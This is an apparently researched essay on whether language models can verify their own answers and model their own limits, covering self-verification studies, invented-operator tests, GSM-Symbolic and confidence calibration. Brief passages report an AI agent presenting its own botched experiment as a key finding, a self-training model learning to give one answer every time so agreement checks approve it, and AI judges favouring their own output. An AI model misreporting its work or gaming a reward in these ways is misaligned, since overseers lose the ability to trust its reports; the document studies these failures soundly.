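Suppose a checker always approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The absolute gap is how much more accurate the approved answers are than all the answers, and the relative gap is that difference divided by the error rate. As accuracy goes from 30% to 60% to 90%, the relative gap goes from 13% to 23% to 31%, while the absolute gap goes from 9 points to 9 to 3. So if models get better at answering but no better at checking, we should expect the relative gap to grow without any growth in the absolute gap.

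Dividing by accuracy roughly removes this effect. When the gap is small, the result is close to (T − F)/F, so 0.12 means the model approved right answers about 12% more often than wrong ones. On this measure, the 0.5-billion model can't check at all and the 72-billion model checks best. Between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters there is little change, although the relative gap nearly triples. The Qwen2 models go from 0.06 to 0.20 at the first step up in size and then stay at about 0.18. The figure keeps rising only in the Llama 2 models, from 0.03 to 0.08 to 0.25. The calculation assumes that a model checks equally well on every question. It may also understate how well the strongest models check, because checking can't improve their results on questions they always get right.

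The trend also depended on the checking method. When the models gave a probability instead of a score, and Song and colleagues kept the top fifth of answers, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.4 points but the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6. They conclude that the smallest models can't improve by checking themselves. That holds for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, but their full results show gains of up to 4.6 points for the smallest Qwen2 model and 2.3 for the smallest Llama 2 model with the probability method.

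In the same study, models also checked each other's answers. A larger checker gained more from the same set of answers, but the same checker gained less when a larger model had written them, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. Scaling therefore has two opposite effects on the gap when a model checks its own work, and the gap could stay flat even if the model became much better at checking, because its errors also became much subtler.

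Some tasks allowed almost no improvement. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen2 model got 41% right and gained at most 0.3 points. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the same model improved from 9% to 26%, but most other models gained nothing. This is surprising because checking a finished Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that models had seen many checked mathematics solutions in pretraining but few checked Sudokus.

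### What changed with reasoning models

The trend in base models did not hold in newer, post-trained models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier approved minus the accuracy of all answers.

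Verifier gain pools answers to different questions, so a model can score well by approving answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones. Suppose a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and approves every answer to the first and none to the second. Its verifier gain is 30 points, although its checks don't help it choose a better answer to either question. Still, in a test of 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted which pairs improved most when one model kept answering until the other approved.

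Larger models had higher verification accuracy. But models that were better at solving problems approved more of their own wrong answers, and they gained no more from checking themselves than weaker solvers did. Verification accuracy alone would not have shown this. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking their own answers, while the reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing.

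Lu and colleagues think reasoning models gain so little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model can write "let me check" without checking well.

If they are right, a gap of zero is compatible with good self-monitoring. Imagine a model whose first attempts are right on 60 of 100 problems. While reasoning, it detects and corrects 20 of its 40 mistakes, so it finishes with 80 right answers. It can't detect the other 20 mistakes, so when someone later asks it to check its work, it approves all 100 answers. It then scores the same as the model that approves answers without reading them, even though it caught half of its mistakes. Experimenters could tell the two apart by stopping the reasoning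 at the first proposed answer and comparing that answer with the final one.

Song and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they had Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters check their own answers, then trained each model on the answers it approved. Within two or three rounds, the gap between checking and producing answers fell almost to zero, at about the same speed for every model size.

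Checking and solving don't always improve together. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models good at producing answers remain weak at checking them, but training a model only to check its answers also makes it better at solving problems.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested how well GPT-5.4-mini chooses among its own answers to 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model answered each problem eight times and then chose one of those answers. At least one of the eight was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right answer on only 41.9%, a shortfall Jain calls a cliff.

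Jain also reports that the model recovered 36% of its headroom, which is the distance between its accuracy with a single answer and the 54.7% that perfect selection would give. From this we can work out the single-answer accuracy, a:

$$\frac{41.9-a}{54.7-a}=0.36\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{41.9-0.36\times 54.7}{0.64}\approx 34.7$$

| | Share of problems | Number of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
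| Single answer, on average | about 35% | about 30 |
| Answer chosen by the model | 41.9% | 36 |
| At least one right answer among eight | 54.7% | 47 |

GPT-5.4-mini passes if its chosen answers have to be right more often than its single answers (42% against 35%), but it fails if it has to choose a right answer whenever it has written one, because it missed 11 of 47. It chose correctly on 77% of those 47 problems, while a random choice would have been right on about 63%. So it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but the improvement over random choice amounts to about six problems.

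The cliff also grows with the number of attempts the experimenter allows, even if the model stays the same. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt gets at least one right answer 57% of the time in eight attempts, and nearly 100% of the time in a hundred. A random choice among its answers is right 10% of the time in both cases.

Jain's claim that the cliff widens with capability needs more evidence. It rests on two models, of which the better solver had the larger shortfall in percentage points. The second model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of the headroom. Jain also found that a stronger model from another family chose better than the original model by 3.5 points, and a weaker one chose worse by 2.3 points, but these are differences of only three and two problems out of 86.

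*SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, an earlier study of open and commercial models, also found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a correct one.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Language models can be much better at checking facts than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote each one in ten different wordings. They trained eight open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, then tested whether each model could recall a fact ("What is the cure?") and check one ("Is this the cure?"). The training data contained no questions of either kind.

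Every model learned to check the facts before it could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up, and did so faster in the larger models. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while checking declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

The pattern also appears in frontier models. GPT-5.4 got 50% right when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right but almost none of the scores. Checking is still more accurate on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, with a score of 0.68 compared with about 0.50 for recall.

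The two studies got their wrong answers from different sources, which explains why this result differs from the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, so a model could often reject a wrong score because it didn't match anything it had learned. Song and colleagues had each model check the wrong answers it had written itself, which are the ones it is most likely to accept. Only this harder test measures whether a model can detect its own mistakes.

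Another experiment suggests that a model may approve a statement just because it is familiar. After the models learned a fact, the researchers replaced its answer in the training sentences and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 behaved similarly with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in the previous or following week than one chosen at random from the top ten.

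Scale narrows the gap between checking and recall for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Smaller versions of the frontier models had a wider gap, and more reasoning didn't close it. Larger models can recall more facts, which leaves fewer that they can only recognise. A model with better self-knowledge could therefore have a smaller gap on factual questions.

### Models as judges of their own work

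Much of the work people give to models has no answer key, so the model has to judge the quality itself and may favour its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the same tests, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It missed its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about what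 the models could do.

A model can prefer its own work without recognising it. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. If a model's standard treats density as informative, the model will draw dense charts and also rate them above simple ones, whoever drew them. Asking the model to check its work can't reveal a mistake in that standard, because the same standard guides both the work and the judgement.

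Models don't always prefer their own output. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the output of stronger models, even though they couldn't match it.

Training can also teach a model to approve everything it writes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the third, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem. Its answers then agreed perfectly, so a check based on agreement would have approved them all.

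### Why checking can be easier without self-knowledge

A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Some problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, which a pocket calculator can do. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions about science or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

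Checking also gives the model a second try. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. It checks an answer by solving the problem again and approves the answer if the two results match. It approves 60% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80% and raises the accuracy of approved answers from 60% to 100%. The model has used no information about itself, and another model with the same success rate on that question would check the answers equally well.

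A successful check is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if the model judges its own answers better than an equally capable model does. The available results mostly suggest the opposite. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most when a model from a different family checked their answers, and that models approved more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar. Xiao and colleagues had similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama's answers better than Llama did.

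This comparison is somewhat biased against finding self-knowledge, however. A model can correct the mistakes it detects while working, so the ones left in its finished answers are mainly those it can't detect. Another model misses different mistakes, so it will catch some of these. A fairer test would have both models judge first attempts, before the model that wrote them can correct them.

Computer-checked proofs are even weaker evidence of self-checking. When a model writes a proof in the language Lean, a separate program checks every step, so an accepted proof is correct even if the model did no checking. A model that has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and cannot identify which attempts are correct, still has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one accepted proof in 500 independent attempts.

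Such proofs could still help test self-knowledge, because the checker grades them exactly and without human effort. Before running it, experimenters could ask the model how likely each of its proofs is to pass. If the model gave higher probabilities to its successful proofs than to its failed proofs of the same theorem, it would be telling its right and wrong answers apart. A second model of similar ability could judge the same proofs as a control.

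## Tests with unfamiliar operators

Models can't answer problems about a newly invented rule from memory, and a program can grade the answers as exactly as Lean grades a proof. Researchers usually build such problems from operators, which are rules that turn inputs into one output, as + turns 3 and 4 into 7. A Boolean operator takes two inputs, each true or false, and its output is also true or false. AND gives true only when both inputs are true. There are four possible pairs of inputs and two possible outputs for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such operators.

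If the prompt fully defines the operator, a wrong answer can't be due to a missing fact about the world. The significance of a right answer depends on what was new. A familiar rule under an invented name tests only whether the model can work from the definition without the usual label. If people seldom write about the rule, the model has also had little practice with it. A problem can also combine familiar parts in a way the model has never seen. A model might handle an invented name easily and still fail on rare logic or new combinations.

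### The Novel Operator Test

In April 2026, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, introduced a test that separates the effect of the name from the effect of the logic. It uses nine Boolean operators. Four have their usual names: AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true) and IF-THEN. The other five have invented names:

| Invented name | Usual name | Both true | Only first true | Only second true | Both false |
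| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIF | A and not B | False | True | False | False |
| TARN | NOR | False | False | False | True |
| QUEX | If B then A | True | True | False | True |
| DREM | XNOR | True | False | False | True |
| ZENT | XOR | False | True | True | False |

ZENT is the control. It has the same logic as XOR, so if a model does worse on ZENT than on XOR, the name must be responsible. The other four operators, which Rao and colleagues call novel, all appear in textbooks but are less common than AND and OR.

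Each prompt gives the operator's truth table and random values for the variables, then asks for the value of a chain such as ((A DREM B) DREM C) DREM D. The depth of a chain is the number of operators in it, from 1 to 10. There were 50 questions for each operator at each depth. These are the percentages of right answers at two depths:

| Model | Familiar, depth 5 | Novel, depth 5 | ZENT, depth 5 | Familiar, depth 8 | Novel, depth 8 | ZENT, depth 8 |
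| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 96.0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| QwQ-32B | 100 | 94.0 | 100 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o and o3-mini kept near-perfect accuracy through depth 10. Llama's gap between familiar and novel operators was 11 points at depth 5 and 28 points at depths 8 and 9. But its accuracy on ZENT, which is also an invented name, stayed between 92% and 100% from depth 6 onwards, so Llama had trouble with the less common logic, not the invented names.

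All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they are old by late 2026. Two of them had almost no room to improve, so the test is probably too easy for current models. Results for newer models on other tests of unfamiliar rules are more mixed.

Some apparent failures came from the standard prompt, which asked for only "True" or "False". At depth 2, GPT-4o mostly gave only that, in replies averaging five tokens, and got 36% of TARN questions right. At depth 3 it wrote out its reasoning anyway and got 98%. When Rao and colleagues told it to show its reasoning on 30 questions at depth 2, its accuracy on TARN rose from 33% to 100%.

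A limit on reply length caused an even more misleading result by making GPT-4o appear to depend on the familiar name XOR. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT at depth 5. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT. Its ZENT replies were longer, averaging about 357 tokens compared with 187 for XOR, so the lower limit cut off many of them before the answer.

### One chain by hand, and the shortcuts

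DREM is true when its two inputs are the same. Take a chain of depth 5 with the six inputs True, False, False, True, False, True:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True DREM False | False |
| 2 | False DREM False | True |
| 3 | True DREM True | True |
| 4 | True DREM False | False |
| 5 | False DREM True | False |

A faster way to evaluate the chain is to count the false inputs. Combining a value with True under DREM leaves it unchanged, and combining it with False reverses it, so the whole chain is true exactly when the number of false inputs is even. Here there are three, so the answer is False. A model that uses this shortcut can skip all five steps, and a deeper chain only adds more values to count.

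Other operators don't require counting. A BLIF chain is true only if the first input is true and all the others are false. At depth 5, with six random inputs, this happens in 1 case in 64. A QUEX chain is false only if the first input is false and all the others are true, so at that depth it is true in 63 cases in 64. A model that always answered "False" for BLIF and "True" for QUEX would score about 98% on both without using the inputs.

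TARN has a weaker shortcut. Let tₙ be the probability that a TARN chain of depth n is true. The chain is true only if the chain before it was false and the new input is false, so

$$t_n=\tfrac12\,(1-t_{n-1}),\qquad t_0=\tfrac12$$

This gives t₅ = 21/64, so always answering "False" is right 67% of the time. Always answering the opposite of the last input is right 83% of the time, because the answer must be False when that input is true, and is True in 21 of 32 cases when it is false.

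| Operator at depth 5 | Best constant answer | Best answer from the last input alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIF | 98% | 98% |
| QUEX | 98% | 98% |
| TARN | 67% | 83% |
| DREM | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 79% | 82% |

A model can use shortcuts to score 82% on the novel operators at depth 5 without a chain of reasoning. Llama's 87.5% is only about five points better. The four familiar operators allow the same shortcuts to the same extent, so comparing the two groups is fair, but the absolute scores look more impressive than they should.

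The shortcuts also make Llama's failures stranger. At depth 9, a QUEX chain is false in only 1 case in 1,024, so a set of 50 questions will usually contain no false chains. Llama scored 40%, so it answered "False" to about 30 questions whose answer was almost certainly "True". Its wrong answers averaged two tokens, while its right answers averaged 340. It was guessing, and did much worse than if it had always answered "True".

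The arithmetic of DREM also undermines Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models confuse DREM with XOR at depths 3 to 5. They based it on checking whether wrong answers matched what a familiar operator would have given. An XOR chain is true when the number of true inputs is odd. XOR and DREM chains always have the same value at even depths, where the number of inputs is odd, and opposite values at odd depths. Every wrong answer to a DREM question at depth 3 or 5 therefore matches XOR, whatever caused it, and no wrong answer at depth 4 can. A model that ignored the definition and treated DREM as XOR would answer every question correctly at depths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

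### Right steps and wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4 did well at almost every depth but made 31 errors on the 450 questions at depth 7. In all 31, it worked through the seven steps correctly, arrived at "True" and then gave "False" as its final answer. Ten of the errors were on ZENT, where its accuracy fell to 80% before returning to 100% at depth 8.

The written working contained the information needed for the right answer. When Rao and colleagues showed Claude each piece of working in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced, it answered correctly all 31 times. GPT-4o did so 30 times. On 300 new questions at the same depth, Claude's errors fell from 34 to none with a prompt that made it find the relevant row of the truth table at each step and state the result before going on.

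The cause isn't known. Rao and colleagues suggest that chains of this length are the first to exceed what the model can reliably summarise, and that the model becomes more careful on longer ones. They also describe the errors as structural because the rate hardly changed with the randomness setting. But when they reran the 31 questions with randomness set to zero, the same error appeared in only 46% of the attempts, so the error isn't firmly tied to particular questions.

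In these 31 cases, Claude followed the rule but then gave a final answer that contradicted the line just above it. Grading only the final answers would wrongly count these as failures to follow the rule. They look more like failures of self-monitoring. But comparing the final answer with the line above doesn't show that Claude could have caught the mistake, because nobody asked it whether its final answer was right or how sure it was.

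### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Changing the meaning of a familiar symbol adds a difficulty that invented names avoid, because the model has to override the meaning it learned in training. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K and alters the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Under one rule, + means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. Under another, every number is read backwards, including the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. Other rules add a constant to every result or convert it to another number base. A program generates new questions from a random seed, so publishing one set doesn't reveal the next.

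Models either received the rule in words or had to infer it from examples. These are the average accuracies over all nine rules:

| Model | Rule given, no examples | 512 examples, no rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.8% | 49.3% |
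| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.2% |

Ordinary arithmetic gets about 20% of the questions right, because some answers don't change. For example, 3 + 4 is still 7 in base 8. Suppose a model applies the new rule correctly to a share f of the questions and falls back on ordinary arithmetic for the rest. Its score is then

$$s=f+0.2\,(1-f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{s-0.2}{0.8}$$

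The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score of 43% could mean that it followed the rule on only 29% of the questions. On the same reading, the largest Qwen model's 82% corresponds to 77%. Within this family, models got better at following a stated rule with every increase in size, but they got better at inferring a rule from examples only up to 32 billion parameters.

Tuning for mathematics made inference worse. After 64 examples, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.7%, while the mathematics version scored 20.4%, about the score from applying ordinary arithmetic. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, also found that inference was the difficult step. They rewrote ten puzzles about number words in abstract symbols. OpenAI's o1-mini did nearly perfectly when the puzzles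 used + and ×, but not reliably when it had to infer what an unfamiliar operator symbol meant. Ten puzzles are a small sample, and solving them requires discovering the rule as well as applying it.

Larger models haven't always handled altered meanings better. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at chance or below. Those models had to choose between "4" and "3" directly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. That may be why the trends differ, though the models also came from different generations.

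The largest drop in accuracy was on addition. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols and asked models to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% right with digits and 7.5% with symbols. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.9% to 16.1%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 96.1% to 6.0%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule of addition.

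A low score doesn't establish that a model lacks the rule. The symbols add a lookup for every digit, and one error makes the whole sum wrong. A model that handled each column correctly 90% of the time would get only 35% of ten-column sums right. Extended reasoning also reduced the drop in performance. On a separate measure of whether models added the digits in each position correctly, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73.8% to 0.8%, while a Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 68.9% to 42.9%. Longer reasoning shouldn't help this much if the model had no rule available. But another language model did the grading for this measure, and the two Llama models differ in their training as well as in how much they write.

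Yan and colleagues also counted cases where a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. Larger Llama models sometimes had more of these than smaller ones, which they take as evidence that scale doesn't bring deeper understanding. But a model has to get one of the two sums right to count as inconsistent, so a very weak model looks consistent because it gets most pairs wrong in both orders. If a model's errors were independent and its accuracy were a, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in a share a(1 − a) of pairs, which is about 1% at 1% accuracy and 25% at 50% accuracy.

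### Familiar parts in new combinations

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested more recent models on finite automata. An automaton of this kind is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states and finally accepts or rejects the string. The model has to design one that accepts exactly the strings in a description, such as all strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a. The researchers collected 90 problems with published solutions and constructed 180 that they couldn't find anywhere. This is how often each model's design was right when asked directly:

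| Model | Published problems | New problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |

All three models answered every question about the definitions correctly, so they had learned what an automaton is. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the published problems came mainly from memory.

However, the new problems were also harder, because they combined several conditions or used deeply nested expressions. A program generated 120 of them, and 51 were in the hardest class, where the smallest correct machine has at least 13 states. The example about the third-to-last symbol needs eight, and many textbook exercises need fewer. A rough calculation suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. If a model gets 84% of four-state machines right and its mistakes are independent slips in their eight transitions, it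 gets each transition right about 98% of the time. A 13-state machine has 26 transitions, so the model should get it right about 57% of the time. GPT-5.1 did much worse on machines of mixed sizes. But the calculation leaves out interpreting a complicated expression, which may be most of the difficulty.

The method also affected the results. Gemini's score rose from 29% to 54% when the prompt told it to try several standard ways of constructing the machine. Under the same prompt, Grok often ran out of time, and the researchers counted these cases as failures.

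The gap is even larger for programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones, such as Brainfuck and Whitespace. The best frontier models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the obscure languages ranged from 0% to 11%. Again, the languages differ in more than familiarity. Brainfuck has just eight commands, and multiplying two numbers takes nested loops, so even a person fluent in both Python and Brainfuck would make more mistakes in Brainfuck.

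The models had less trouble combining the invented Boolean operators. When Rao and colleagues mixed different operators in one chain, GPT-4o scored between 82% and 100% and made most of its errors at depth 7. Claude Sonnet 4 made 19 errors, and in 17 of them its working was again correct and only the final answer was wrong.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Much of the argument about pattern matching goes back to *GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They took 100 questions from GSM8K and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The versions required the same reasoning, but accuracy fell. In another experiment, they added a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%, with GPT-4o dropping from 94.9% to 63.0%.

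Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models on the changed names and numbers. Versions of the same question tend to be easy or hard together, so 50 versions are much weaker evidence than 50 unrelated questions. Once they allowed for this, only eight models showed a significant change, even before correcting for running 20 tests. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for that removed the effect in four of the eight models.

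The researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns for two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B. They suggest different weaknesses for others, such as arithmetic with large numbers in phi-2, whose deficit disappeared when it could write code. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

A replication in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the irrelevant clauses. Apple hadn't released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and the models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. But many of the new clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. One said that an item had cost €12 last month, which left the reader with two possible prices. GPT-5.5 then checked all 945 clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant, such as a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity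 in the question. On those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the falls was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that ambiguous questions caused most of the original collapse, but weaker evidence that they caused all of it. At about 95% accuracy, 117 questions give a margin of error of roughly four points, and the check may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. The two models that judged relevance often disagreed, and the second kept 36% of the clauses, but the result was the same with either model. In other settings, distractions can still matter. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate as the distracting text became more similar to the question.

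### Whether failures show pattern matching

The best evidence for pattern matching comes from tests that change only the words. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) used yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt supplies all the probabilities. They replaced only the names, such as "smoking" and "cancer", with X₁ and X₂. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five smaller models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. It fell by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, where everyday knowledge suggests an answer, but rose on stories about water. When the original names were already nonsense words, replacing them made almost no difference. This pattern is more easily explained by models answering from prior beliefs about topics such as smoking than by the questions becoming harder.

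The habit was nearly as strong in larger models. The average fall was 6.7 points in nine models with 70 to 671 billion parameters, compared with 7.6 points in models with 4 to 14 billion. However, these models answered without written reasoning.

However, most of the large drops in performance have a second explanation. The symbols in the addition test create more chances for error, the new automata are bigger, and the obscure programming languages are awkward for anyone to use. Short reply limits and ambiguous wording also caused large failures, which disappeared when researchers fixed these problems. A model that fails under unfamiliar conditions may have no rule, or it may apply a rule unreliably, as people do when they add in an unfamiliar notation.

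There is also direct evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can go beyond similarity to their training examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a row of cells that changes according to three-way XOR, but never graded them on one of the eight possible input patterns. Changing any single input reverses the output of XOR, so the hidden pattern's nearest neighbours all have the opposite output, and Gray proves that standard methods based on similarity must get it wrong. Some of the networks still learned it perfectly, because a mistake on the hidden pattern caused visible mistakes a step later.

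In a short training run covering all eight patterns, 8 of 80 networks succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 succeeded. Gray leaves open when large language models learn this way. The result shows that transformers can do more than interpolate, but a particular model may still have only interpolated on a particular test.

The same model can follow the rule on some problems and guess on others. Llama 3.1 70B worked out some QUEX chains in hundreds of tokens and guessed at others in two tokens. It therefore makes more sense to ask when a model follows the rule than whether it can, and a model with a good self-model would be able to say when it does.

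### Confidence on new rules

If a test blocks the shortcuts, success on a new operator shows that the model followed a rule. That success is evidence of self-modelling only if the experimenters also measure the model's confidence and find that it falls where errors rise.

None of the operator tests described here includes such a measurement. The closest is in the study of cause and effect, where Yu and Zhou measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, yes or no. When they replaced the names, confidence fell two to five times as much on questions that the model then got wrong as on those it still got right. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 13.5 points for wrong answers and 2.5 for right ones.

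Yu and Zhou describe this as conscious uncertainty, which goes well beyond the evidence. The same probability determines both the answer and the confidence, so the two are bound to be related. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. If new names lower this to 70%, the answer stays the same and confidence falls by 10 points. If they lower it to 45%, the answer changes to "no" with a confidence of 55%, a fall of 25 points. Any moderate shift that changes the answer will also bring confidence close to 50%. The comparison also includes only questions the model got right with the original names, so it doesn't show how well confidence separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones.

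Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave physical constants and units new values, and found that larger models were less accurate and had more false confidence. Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues, in *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail*, swapped the names of built-in Python functions, and some models became more confident in their wrong predictions as they got bigger. If scaling brought a general self-model, confidence should have fallen along with accuracy. But both studies used terms that already had a familiar meaning, which could lead a model to a confident mistake. An invented name like QUEX has no earlier meaning, so the results may not apply to tests that use invented names.

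The kind of error may matter too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that, on ordinary benchmarks, confidence was lowest when models failed at reasoning and highest when they hallucinated, at 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 after. Errors on a fully defined operator are failures of reasoning. A model could therefore judge its own performance accurately on operators but be badly overconfident about facts, in which case it would not have a general self-model.

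The existing accuracy figures already show what confidence would have to track:

| | Depth 7 | Depth 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ZENT | 80.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ZENT | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, novel operators | 93.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, novel operators | 84.0% | 66.5% |

If a model based its confidence on chain length, or on which questions are hard for models in general, its confidence would fall in every row because all the chains get longer. Only information specific to each model would make Claude's confidence rise from depth 7 to depth 8 while Llama's fell on the novel operators and stayed level on ZENT. As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured confidence on chains like these, in these models or newer ones.

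## How to design a test with held-out task families

One experiment can cover all three criteria if its prompts define every task from scratch and if, on the same set of questions, each model predicts its success, answers, judges its answers and chooses among them. Recording confidence on invented operators is easy, but the experimenters also have to make models of different sizes comparable, keep the tasks unfamiliar, and include enough kinds of task for the result to generalize to other kinds.

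### Models that differ only in size

Studies disagree about the effect of size partly because they compare very different models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds a consistent link between size and metacognitive ability, but its evidence comes from models with under 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of undisclosed size, usually on different tasks. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no such link in five model configurations. Accuracy rose with size, but the quality of the confidence ranking stayed about the same.

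A better comparison would use perhaps five sizes, all trained on the same text and then post-trained in the same way. Training each size twice, from different random starting points, would show how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance. Each model also needs a comparison model of similar accuracy that was trained on different text. If both were trained on the same text, they might share so many weaknesses that the comparison model's confidence would predict the first model's successes as well as the first model's own confidence does.

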